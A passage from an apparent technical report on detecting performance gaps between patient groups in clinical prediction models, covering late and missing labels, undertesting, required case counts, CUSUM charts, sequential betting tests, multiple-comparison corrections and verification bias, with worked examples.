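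A hospital may guess wrong about which group is disadvantaged. In *Extent of Follow-Up on Abnormal Cancer Screening*, Khoong, Rivadeneira and colleagues (2022) examined records from five California public hospital systems between July 2015 and June 2017. Of 4,132 patients with an abnormal fecal immunochemical test, which looks for hidden blood in stool as a sign of colon cancer, only 42% had a colonoscopy by the end of the program year. The table shows the relative risk of not having one, adjusted for the other characteristics. A value below 1 means the group missed its colonoscopy less often than the comparison group.

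| Group | Comparison group | Relative risk of no colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Language other than English or Spanish | English | 0.88 |
| Asian | Non-Hispanic White | 0.89 |
| Hispanic | Non-Hispanic White | 0.90 |
| Aged 65 or older | Aged 50–54 | 1.12 |
| Insured by Medicaid | Privately insured | 1.15 |
| Uninsured | Privately insured | 1.47 |
| Patients at site E | Patients at site A | 1.48 |

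The first three results go against the usual pattern, although each confidence interval reaches 0.99, so the differences may be very small. Hospital site and lack of insurance mattered more. The study also included 1,702 women with suspicious mammograms, 64% of whom had a biopsy within 21 days. Only the site, not race or language, predicted whose biopsy was late. The paper is inconsistent about whether site A was the best or the worst at timely biopsy, so it supports a difference between sites but not a ranking. A hospital therefore has to measure its own delays, for each test and each group, to know whose labels are late.

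### Care elsewhere and loss to follow-up

A hospital often cannot tell whether a patient had no follow-up or had it somewhere else. Four of the five health systems that Khoong and colleagues studied sent some patients to outside specialists for colonoscopy. The data came from the systems' own electronic records, so some colonoscopies that appear to be missing may have taken place without the results reaching those records.

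Pooling records can reveal a cancer even if a different hospital found it. The San Francisco mammography registry that Karliner and colleagues used collects data from many facilities and links them once a year to the California Cancer Registry, which supplies the previous year's cancer diagnoses. The annual link adds a delay, though, and the mammography registry still had no biopsy on record for 10% to 12% of the suspicious mammograms after a year. Some of those women may have had a biopsy elsewhere, and others none.

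At Tufts, 27 of the 368 patients (7%) had no final answer after at least a year, and Kumar and colleagues had no data on why. Chinese patients waited longer than others. They were not detectably more likely to remain without an answer, but 27 patients are too few to rule out a difference. Chinese patients were also more likely to have their care split between organizations, with 40% having a primary care doctor outside the hospital, compared with 22% of other patients.

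Some patients lost to follow-up return years later. Ramirez and colleagues write that most women lost to follow-up after an abnormal mammogram eventually return, probably with more advanced cancer. A hospital that dropped these women from its fairness check, or counted them as healthy, would overlook some of the patients who most needed a correct prediction.

Studies of delay also have missing data. The six-city team excluded 72 of its initial 366 charts because the mammogram result was unavailable. The charts of 18% of the women it studied did not state their ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it from national origin, surname or language.

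### Patients whom nobody tests

Other patients stay in the hospital's care but never have the test that would settle the label. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe the usual way of handling them, which is to record them as not having the condition. Let *y* be 1 if a patient has the condition and 0 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 if someone tests the patient and 0 if not. If the test is always accurate, the recorded label is

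recorded label = *t* × *y*.

A recorded label of 0 can mean that the patient tested negative or that nobody tested the patient. Developers of models for sepsis and hospital-acquired infections often accept this ambiguity, because a model trained only on tested patients might work only for the small fraction who get tested.

The paper defines two ways in which testing can differ between groups. Disparate censorship means that the overall testing rates differ, P₀(*t*) ≠ P₁(*t*), where the subscript is the group. Undertesting means that patients in one group are less likely to have a test than patients in the other group with the same risk *r*. Formally, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

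∫ max(0, P₀(*t*|*r*) − P₁(*t*|*r*)) d*r* > 0.

The integral adds up the gaps in testing rates at every level of risk where group 1 is tested less often. Gaps in the other direction count as zero, so they cannot cancel out the gaps that are counted.

Either problem can occur without the other, as the two groups from the invented model show. Suppose their predicted risks of 60%, 20% and 5% are correct, and doctors test Group 2 at the rates in the second column. The other columns give two possibilities for Group 1.

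| Risk | Group 2 tested | Group 1 tested, same standard | Group 1 tested, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| 20% | 75 of 150 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| 5% | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| All | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

When doctors apply the same testing standard to both groups, they test 30% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. This gap is disparate censorship, but it arises because Group 1 has more high-risk patients, and neither group is undertested. When doctors apply the stricter standard to Group 1, the overall testing rates are equal, but Group 1 is undertested at every level of risk. A hospital that compared only the overall rates would suspect undertesting in the first case and miss it in the second.

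The first situation still affects the labels. If doctors choose whom to test at random within each risk level, about 54 of Group 2's 100 cases (54%) go untested, compared with 63 of Group 1's 150 (42%). The record shows these untested cases as free of the condition, which can distort a measured gap even though doctors tested both groups at the same rate within each risk level.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens also examined when such labels produce a model that ranks one group's patients less accurately. If the groups have the same mix of characteristics, and the same characteristics imply the same risk, no gap should appear even with undertesting, because the model cannot tell the groups apart. When the mix differed in simulations, the gap in AUC grew as the higher-risk group received fewer tests, but it never exceeded 0.01 when the lower-risk group was undertested, because that group had few cases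 to miss. Gaps also appeared when the same characteristics implied different risks in the two groups and the testing rule did not follow those risks.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that a patient's characteristics determine the outcome exactly and that doctors test almost everyone above some cutoff and few below it. The researchers could also check their models against the true outcomes because they had simulated them, but a hospital doesn't have these outcomes for untested patients.

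### Evidence from hospital records

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV between 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients. Black patients had significantly lower rates of blood counts, basic metabolic panels (which measure salts, sugar and kidney function), blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gas tests and a blood test for heart failure. This shows disparate censorship but, as the paper acknowledges, does not prove undertesting, because the comparison did not account for how ill the patients were.

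A later study, *Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), came closer to doing so by pairing each Black patient with a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). It used emergency department visits at the same Boston hospital and at the University of Michigan's hospital. Before matching, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients in Boston had a blood count, a gap of 9.1 points. Matching cut the gap to 1.7 points, so most of the original gap reflected differences in age, complaint and urgency.

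| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

The remaining differences are small but similar at both hospitals. Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures (a gap of 0.9 percentage points), which matters for a sepsis label that depends on that test. They had more troponin tests, so their heart attack labels could be more complete than White patients' while their sepsis labels are less complete. Matched patients may not be equally ill, even with the same complaint and triage score. Nurses may also score Black and White patients differently, although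 leaving the triage score out of the matching gave similar results. In Boston, the matched pairs covered only 51% of visits by Black patients and 19% of visits by White patients.

Admission decisions can limit what a hospital learns, just as testing decisions can. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) used MIMIC records to estimate the risk of death at which doctors admit patients to intensive care. Black patients were admitted less often than White patients (4.3% against 7.4%), but their estimated threshold was lower (a 3.9% risk of death against 4.7%), so by this estimate their lower admission rate did not come from a stricter standard. Asian patients were admitted more often than Black patients (5.4%), yet had the highest estimated threshold (6.4%). These thresholds come from a statistical model because the records don't show how ill a patient would have had to be for a doctor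 to decide differently.

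## How long does it take to detect a gap between groups?

A gap between groups can take years to detect, even if every label that arrives is correct and the labelled patients are typical of the rest. Chance alone makes measured rates differ between groups, so a hospital needs enough patients with the condition to tell a real gap from a random one. When the condition is rare or one group is small, those patients arrive slowly.

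### How many patients one test needs

Suppose a model catches 80% of cases in a larger group and 70% in a smaller one. The condition affects 2% of patients, and 10% of patients belong to the smaller group. The hospital plans to run a single statistical test. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap if there is one. The second figure is the test's power. A standard formula gives the number of confirmed cases the hospital needs in the smaller group:

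n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 9) / 0.10² ≈ 179.

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, counting gaps in either direction, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The terms 0.70 × 0.30 and 0.80 × 0.20 measure how much each group's results vary by chance. The 9 appears because the larger group has nine times as many cases. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

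One patient in 500 both has the condition and belongs to the smaller group. To find 179 such patients, the hospital must run the model on about 89,000 patients, which takes four and a half years at 20,000 patients a year. After one year it would have 40 such cases and about a one-in-four chance of detecting the gap. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Cases needed in the smaller group | Years needed |
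|---|---|---|
| None | 179 | 4.5 |
| Gap of 20 points (80% and 60%) | 51 | 1.3 |
| Gap of 5 points (80% and 75%) | 645 | 16 |
| Condition affects 10% of patients | 179 | 0.9 |
| Groups of equal size | 291 in each | 1.5 |

The number of cases needed also depends on the rates themselves. Detecting a ten-point gap takes 85 cases if the rates are 98% and 88%, but 216 if they are 55% and 45%, because results vary more by chance when the rate is near 50%. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) uses a similar formula to compare how biased two classifiers are.

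### What late and lost labels add

A label delay lengthens the test by roughly the same amount, because the hospital has to wait for the last patients' labels. A 30-day delay adds little to a four-and-a-half-year test, but a two-year wait to find missed cancers would extend it to six and a half years.

The label delay matters most when cases are plentiful. Suppose 15% of patients have the condition, the two groups are the same size, and the true positive rates are 80% and 60%. The test needs only about 1,050 patients, who arrive in 19 days. If their labels take eight weeks, the hospital gets a result after 75 days, having spent 56 of them waiting for labels.

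Losing labels from the smaller group delays detection far more than losing the same share from the larger group. If 30% of the smaller group's labels never arrive, the original test takes 6.2 years instead of 4.5. If 30% of the larger group's labels are lost instead, it takes 4.6 years. Both estimates assume that the labels are missing completely at random.

All these times start when the gap opens. If a gap opens two years after launch, a test that includes every patient since launch will underestimate it, because two years of those patients came before the gap.

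### Groups too small to test

Published audits often rely on far fewer cases than the example requires. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates by race in a diabetes dataset where one group had 43 readmissions from 38 patients and another had 31 from 24. With 31 cases and a true positive rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and wider if some cases come from the same patient.

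That paper also tested the same models under different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision. In one set of comparisons, the settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval included the pass mark, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. When a sample is too small to show clearly whether a model passes, a trivial technical difference can change the result.

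Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this range of group sizes the "no-power" zone. For example, suppose a model catches 80% of cases elsewhere, and a subgroup has only two cases. Even if the model misses both, the result isn't significant, because a model that performed equally well in the subgroup would still miss both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which is above the 2.5% that a two-sided 5% test allows in each direction.

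A non-significant result in a small group is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the group equally well. *KAISEN* deals with this by reporting the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of patients with the condition in the smallest group and *p* is an assumed rate of 30%. In *KAISEN*'s synthetic data, the average gap between age groups was 11 points, and it was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The minimum detectable gap was 33 points, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference. When the researchers split patients by both race and insurance, the smallest group averaged three patients with the condition. The minimum detectable gap was then 102 points, which is larger than any gap can be.

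### Why monthly checks cause false alarms

Few hospitals would wait four and a half years before looking at their data, but testing each month's new labels raises the chance of a false alarm. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, a paper on monitoring question-answering software, do the same calculation for 100 independent checks and get 99.4%.

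If each month's test instead includes all labels since launch, the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. The risk is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 32% after 50, and it keeps rising as long as the tests continue.

A simple correction for repeated testing is to make each test stricter than the last. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried setting the false-alarm rate to α/2 for the first test, α/4 for the second, α/8 for the third, and so on. These rates add up to no more than α, but if α is 5%, the tenth test has a threshold of about 0.005%. In experiments with credit, census and health insurance data, this correction detected gaps more slowly than the betting method described below. Repeating the test without a correction was sometimes faster, but it greatly inflated the false-alarm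 rate.

### Adding up small changes with a CUSUM chart

Factories and hospitals have long used the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to detect small, lasting changes. The chart adds up evidence over time, so it can detect a change even if no single month looks alarming. It can also be used to monitor a gap between groups.

1. Measure the gap over a baseline period and take its average, μ₀.
2. Choose an allowance κ, the amount of widening to ignore in each period.
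3. In each new period *t*, measure the gap S*ₜ* and update the running total: C*ₜ* = max(0, C*ₜ*₋₁ + S*ₜ* − μ₀ − κ).
4. Raise an alarm when C*ₜ* reaches a threshold *h*.

The table shows an invented example with a baseline gap of 5 points, an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 15.

| Quarter | Measured gap | Gap minus baseline and allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
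| 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 | 13 | 6 | 20 (alarm) |

The total never falls below zero, so a long good period does not build up credit that would hide a later problem.

Two numbers describe how well a chart works. The average run length, ARL₀, is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The expected detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, write them as

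ARL₀ = E[τ] with no change, and delay = E[τ − τ* | τ > τ*] after a change,

where τ is the time of the alarm and τ* is the time of the change. Raising the threshold *h* lengthens both.

A CUSUM chart with an average run length of 20 months can give a false alarm sooner than that. If the risk of a false alarm is the same every month, the chance of at least one in the first 20 months is 64%. Any CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm, so the hospital has to decide how often it is willing to investigate one.

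### Betting that the model is unfair

A sequential test lets staff check the results as often as they like while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a stated level. Chugg and colleagues built a sequential test for fairness in which an imaginary gambler bets that the model treats two groups differently. If the model is fair, the gambler cannot make money on average, so growing wealth is evidence of a gap.

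To test for a gap in true positive rates, each round takes two patients with the condition, one from each group. Let *Y* be 1 if the model flagged the patient and 0 if it missed them. The gambler starts with wealth K₀ = 1, and after round *t* the wealth is

K*ₜ* = K*ₜ*₋₁ × [1 + λ*ₜ*(*Y*_larger − *Y*_smaller)].

The stake λ*ₜ* has to be set before anyone sees the round's results. The table shows five invented rounds with a fixed stake of 0.5.

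| Round | Patient in larger group | Patient in smaller group | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged | Missed | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Flagged | Flagged | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Flagged | Missed | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Missed | Flagged | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Flagged | Missed | 1.5 | 1.69 |

The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. After round 5, the gambler would need seven more wins in a row to reach 20.

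If the true positive rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, this can happen for at most 5% of fair models, because a larger share would by itself push the average wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1. Ville's inequality makes this argument exact. The 5% limit holds however long the test runs and however often staff check it. It also holds if both groups' rates change over time, as long as they stay equal.

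In practice, Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each round according to earlier results, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative stake bets that the model does better in the smaller group. They show that the average time to an alarm grows roughly in proportion to

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)),

where Δ is the gap. As with the single test, small gaps take much longer to detect.

In the hospital example, with rates of 80% and 70%, the best fixed stake is about 0.26. Wealth grows by about 1.3% per pair, so reaching 20 takes about 225 pairs, or 5.6 years at 40 cases a year from the smaller group. Pairing cases one to one leaves most of the larger group's cases unused. Chugg and colleagues suggest waiting until both groups have new results, then averaging the results accumulated in each group before betting. Comparing each case in the smaller group with the average of nine in the larger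 group, at a stake of 0.5, cuts the time to about 120 rounds, or three years. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume the size and direction of the gap are known when the stake is set.

The method is most useful when the gap is larger than expected. If the smaller group's true positive rate were 50% instead of 70%, a stake of 0.5 would trigger the alarm after about 32 pairs, or ten months, even without averaging. A hospital that had committed to a single test after four and a half years would have to wait until then to detect the gap.

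### Small gaps and late changes

A hospital may want to ignore gaps too small to matter. To allow this, Chugg and colleagues subtract a tolerance ε from each result before betting. The gambler splits the starting money between two bets, one for each direction of the gap, and the alarm threshold rises to 2/α, or 40 when α is 0.05. The time to an alarm then depends on 1/(Δ − ε)², so with a tolerance of 5 points, a ten-point gap takes at least four times as long to detect as it would with no tolerance.

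The betting test can raise an alarm but cannot show that a model is fair. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a sequential test that can reach either conclusion. After each patient, it compares how well the data fit a gap within the tolerance and a gap outside it, and it stops when one fits much better. In their experiments, the test often ran out of data before reaching a conclusion about models with gaps close to the tolerance. Gaps in true positive rates took more data to assess than gaps in the share of patients flagged, because only patients with the condition count toward the true positive rate. The stopping thresholds are practical choices and do not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

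A gambler with a fixed stake also takes longer to detect a gap if the model starts out fair. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 80% for the first 200 pairs, and the gambler keeps staking 0.26. Wins and losses are equally common, but a loss followed by a win leaves less than the starting amount (0.74 × 1.26 = 0.93), so wealth typically falls to about 0.11. If the ten-point gap then opens, the gambler needs about 390 more pairs to reach 20, instead of 225. Adjusting the stake reduces this loss because the stake tends to shrink while the model is fair.

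Another remedy is to start a new bet at every round and follow whichever is richest. With the same stake in every bet, the largest wealth is

M*ₜ* = max(1, M*ₜ*₋₁) × [1 + λ*ₜ*(*Y*_larger − *Y*_smaller)].

This is a CUSUM chart built from bets, with a floor of 1 instead of 0. *E-detectors* (2022) proved that raising an alarm when the chart reaches 1/α gives an average run length of at least 1/α. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), this approach was the first to provably control run length in many problems where the shape of the data's distribution is unknown.

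The new guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur but no longer caps the chance of ever having one. At 40 rounds a year, raising an alarm when wealth reaches 20 guarantees an average of only six months before a false alarm. Guaranteeing an average of ten years requires a threshold of 400, which takes twice as many rounds to reach as 20 does, starting from a wealth of 1.

### When labels arrive late or out of order

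A CUSUM chart needs a measured gap for each period, so someone has to decide when a period's labels are complete. If the hospital groups patients by prediction date, it cannot plot March until March's labels are in, so a chart for 30-day readmission runs at least a month behind. If staff plot March early and add late labels afterwards, March's gap and every later total change, which may add or remove past alarms.

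Plotting a period with too few labels can also cause false alarms. *KAISEN*'s chart uses the absolute size of the gap, so it has the upward bias Ceross and Zhu described. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 70%. The average measured gap is then 5.2 points with 100 labelled cases in each group, and 7.3 points with 50. If half the labels started arriving too late for the chart, the average gap would rise by 2.1 points. With *KAISEN*'s allowance of half a point, the running total would pass a threshold of 31 points in about 19 periods, although the model had not changed.

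Some charts run in continuous time rather than over fixed periods. Gomon, Nelissen and Putter (2022) developed one, the CGR-CUSUM, for outcomes that can occur at any point during follow-up, and tried it on the Dutch register of joint replacements. Older charts of this type need the user to specify the size of the change in advance, and a wrong guess can cause false alarms or long delays. The CGR-CUSUM estimates this size from the data. They designed it to monitor the quality of care, so a hospital would have to adapt it to compare a model's performance between groups.

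The betting test can process labels in the order they arrive because it needs only a result from each group and a stake set beforehand. The group with fewer new cases limits the number of bets, so a backlog in that group slows the test even if the other group's labels arrive on time.

When labels arrive late, the false-alarm guarantee holds only under certain conditions. For a system that does not change, Dubey and Huo require that lateness be unrelated to the outcome, that wealth be updated in order of arrival, and that each stake be set before its batch of labels arrives. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses a similar condition for delayed human audits. The delay must be independent of the audit result, given what the auditor knows when requesting it.

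Medical labels can easily break this rule. In cancer screening, labels for flagged cancers arrive long before labels for missed ones, so the early labels make the model look better than it is. If this difference in timing varies between groups, the test may respond to the timing rather than to the model's performance. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes the same problem in experiments. Most sequential methods assume that subjects come in a fixed order, but if a treatment affects how soon outcomes appear, it also affects which subjects have a result at any given time.

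### Tests of the methods on simulated changes

*KAISEN* tested a CUSUM chart on synthetic patients with known outcomes. The chart compared commercially insured patients with those who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes. In each period of 1,200 patients, it recorded the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. The researchers used eight periods to set the baseline. From the twentieth period, they progressively lowered the model's scores for uninsured and Medicaid patients so that it missed more of their cases.

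They repeated this for 16 diseases and three random versions of the patient population, making 48 runs. They set the alarm threshold at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the baseline gap.

| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 periods (1,800 patients) | 59 | 10 periods |
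| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 periods (3,000 patients) | 27 | 21 periods |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 periods (3,400 patients) | 11 | 52 periods |

At a hospital with 20,000 patients a year, the average time to a false alarm would be about seven months at the lowest threshold and three years at the highest. The average delays exclude changes the chart never detected, so they understate the drawbacks of a high threshold.

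The errors depended on the patient population far more than on the disease. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. This second population had the noisiest baseline, so the program set the highest threshold where a change was hardest to see. A threshold that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another. *KAISEN* recommends that each hospital choose an acceptable average run length, set the threshold on its own data from a stable period, and repeat this when its patient population changes.

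Detecting a gap was also much easier in these tests than it would be in many real settings. The diseases affected 17% to 38% of patients, and the disadvantaged group made up about 30% of patients, so each period contained roughly 60 to 140 cases from that group. In the hospital example, 1,200 patients would include only two or three cases from the smaller group, so even collecting a reliable baseline would take years.

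*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) looked directly at label delay, using a survey of mental health among technology workers and a model that predicts whether a person has sought treatment. It simulated a gradual concept drift in which people whose mental health interfered with their work became less likely to seek treatment. The drift ran over 20 steps of 500 people each, or 1.7 days per step at an assumed 300 people a day.

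An alarm sounded when the model's positive predictive value was more than 5 percentage points below its starting level of 78%.

| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, after about 10 days |
| One week | Step 10, after about 17 days |
| One month | None during the simulation |
| One year | None during the simulation |

The simulation covered only about 35 days, so a one-month delay left almost no time for an alarm. If it had continued, the same drop would have triggered an alarm at about step 24, or 40 days, with a one-month delay, and after a little over a year with a one-year delay. Between the drop and the alarm, the model would have made about 9,000 predictions with the one-month delay and about 110,000 with the one-year delay.

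The alarm rule was also crude. With immediate labels, the alarm sounded at step 6, stopped for three steps and sounded again at step 10. The researchers did not set the rule to achieve a particular false-alarm rate. They also tracked all respondents together. Measurements for any one subgroup would have been noisier because it would have supplied fewer labels per step.

### Watching many subgroups at once

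Each extra comparison is another chance for a false alarm. A hospital that tests 20 independent gaps at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if it tests each gap only once.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to meet a significance level of 0.25%. In the hospital example, the smaller group would then need about 340 cases instead of 179, and the test would take eight and a half years.

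Chugg and colleagues apply the same idea to betting. To compare J + 1 groups, they list the groups in some order, bet on each neighboring pair, and raise the alarm when the wealth from any of the J bets reaches J/α. With five groups there are four bets, so at α = 0.05 the threshold rises from 20 to 80. Because wealth multiplies from round to round, the higher threshold adds only about 46% to the number of rounds.

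The order of the groups matters. If four groups have true positive rates of 80%, 75%, 70% and 65% and are listed in that order, every bet is on a five-point gap, although the best-served and worst-served groups are 15 points apart. Detecting a five-point gap takes at least nine times as long as detecting a 15-point one. Comparing every group with the best-served one also takes three bets and avoids this problem, provided the hospital chooses that group before the test begins.

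Other corrections allow some false alarms to find more real gaps. They control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged gaps that are not real. *KAISEN* uses the best-known one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real gap. With 20 tests and a 5% limit, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/20, and flags the *k* gaps with the smallest p-values. If it flags only one gap, that gap's p-value must be at most 0.25%, but if it flags four, each p-value only has to be at most 1%.

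Dolin and colleagues recommend methods of this type for hospitals that run many monitors at once. One of them, e-BH, uses the wealth from betting tests instead of p-values. With 20 tests, it flags a single gap if the wealth from that gap's test reaches 400, or four gaps if the wealth from each of their tests reaches 100. It remains valid when the tests share patients, as they do when a hospital compares the same people by sex, race and age.

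*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tested another way to flag groups whose gaps exceed a tolerance. In simulations with two groups, the method's false flagging rate stayed below 5%. When only one group's gap exceeded the tolerance, the method flagged close to half of the groups, which is the correct proportion.

Late labels make some of these corrections stricter. Some methods use the outcomes of earlier tests to decide how strict the next one should be, but those outcomes may not be known yet. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) handles a delay of *d* steps by assigning tests in rotation to *d* + 1 separate sequences. Each sequence gets its feedback before its next test, but must use a level of α/(*d* + 1). With monthly tests, a three-month delay and an α of 5%, there are four sequences, each tested at a level of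 1.25%.

### The cost of combining small groups

With a fixed number of labels, a hospital has to trade off faster detection, fewer false alarms and a more detailed breakdown of its patients. Combining small groups gives each comparison more cases but can hide the group that needs attention.

Combining small groups makes sense when there is a reason to expect the same problem in all of them, such as a shared language barrier or scans from the same old machine. Suppose a hospital combines four small groups of equal size. If the model has the same 20-point gap in all four, the hospital detects it in about a quarter of the time it would need with one group, because cases arrive four times as fast. If only one group has the gap, the combined gap is 5 points. Detecting that takes about 16 times as many cases, so even with cases arriving four times as fast, the hospital waits about four times as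 long as if it had watched that group alone.

Another option is to keep the groups separate but use data from all of them to estimate each group's performance. In hierarchical shrinkage, a statistical model pulls a small group's estimate towards the overall average, and the pull is stronger when the group has fewer cases. Suppose the AI detects 12 of 20 cases in a small group, or 60%, compared with 80% overall. If the overall average has the same weight as 40 extra cases, the group's estimate becomes (12 + 32)/60 = 73%. The estimate is less erratic, but a real 20-point gap would look like 7 points.

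*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends shrinkage only as an interim measure. The paper concerns groups whose predictions depend heavily on which of several equally good models the developers chose. When an audit marks such a group as high priority, the hospital can also collect more data or restrict use of the model until more is known. Unlabelled records can sometimes reduce the number of new labels needed. For a small group with a rare condition, restricting use may be the only way to protect patients during the years it takes to collect enough cases.

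## What goes wrong when a gap is measured from the labels that have arrived?

Collecting more cases makes a measured gap more precise, but the gap will still be wrong if the labelled cases differ from the unlabelled ones. They usually differ, because patients the model flags are more likely to be tested, and to be tested soon. The resulting error can make it look as if the model works better for the group it actually serves worse.

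### A gap that points the wrong way

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. The model flags 80 of the patients with the disease in group A and 70 in group B. Ninety days later, the hospital calculates each group's true positive rate from the diagnoses recorded so far.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the model flagged | 80 | 70 |
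| Of these, diagnosis on record by day 90 | 76 (95%) | 49 (70%) |
| Patients with the disease whom the model missed | 20 | 30 |
| Of these, diagnosis on record by day 90 | 12 (60%) | 6 (20%) |
| Apparent true positive rate | 76 of 88 = 86% | 49 of 55 = 89% |
| Real true positive rate | 80% | 70% |

Group B appears 3 points better off when it is really 10 points worse off. Both apparent rates are too high because missed cases are more likely than flagged ones to be absent from the record. The error is larger in Group B, where most of the missed patients still have no diagnosis.

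The size of the error follows a simple rule. Let *a* be the share of flagged cases with a diagnosis on record, and *b* the same share for missed cases. Then

apparent TPR/(1 − apparent TPR) = (*a*/*b*) × TPR/(1 − TPR).

In Group A, *a*/*b* is about 1.6, which raises the apparent odds that the model caught a case from 4 to 6.3. In Group B it is 3.5, which raises them from 2.3 to 8.2. Missing labels distort the apparent rate only through this ratio. If Group B had diagnoses for just 20% of its flagged cases and 20% of its missed ones, the hospital would have only 20 cases, but the apparent rate would be correct. A hospital should therefore compare how complete the labels are for flagged and unflagged patients within each group, as well as between groups.

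### Verification bias

This error is called verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects which patients have their true condition checked. Begg and Greenes described it under that name in 1983, along with a correction. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) traces an older name, work-up bias, to 1978 and gives an example of a test that catches 80% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. If doctors verify everyone who tests positive but only 10% of those who test negative, the test appears to catch 98% of cases and clear only 47% of healthy people.

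Doctors often have good reasons not to check a negative result. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of scans for spreading cancer, where a clean scan gives the surgeon no site to biopsy. In other cases the definitive test is too risky for a patient who is probably well.

Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

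The same bias affects AI models in use. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) class it as one of the earliest known cases of a prediction affecting the data used to judge it, in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. The bias requires only that the prediction affect who gets tested, and is separate from the problem of treatment changing the outcome.

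### How each measure goes wrong

To see the effect on other measures, suppose the model also flags 120 healthy patients in Group A and 130 in Group B, for a total of 200 flagged patients in each group. Suppose too that a patient's chance of being labelled depends only on their group and whether the model flagged them. By day 90 the hospital has labels for 95% of flagged and 60% of unflagged patients in Group A, and for 70% and 20% in Group B.

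The hospital could leave out patients without labels, or it could record them as free of the disease, as many developers do.

| Measure | Truth (A, B) | Unlabelled patients left out (A, B) | Unlabelled patients recorded as negative (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80%, 70% | 86%, 89% | 86%, 89% |
| False positive rate | 13%, 14% | 20%, 37% | 14%, 16% |
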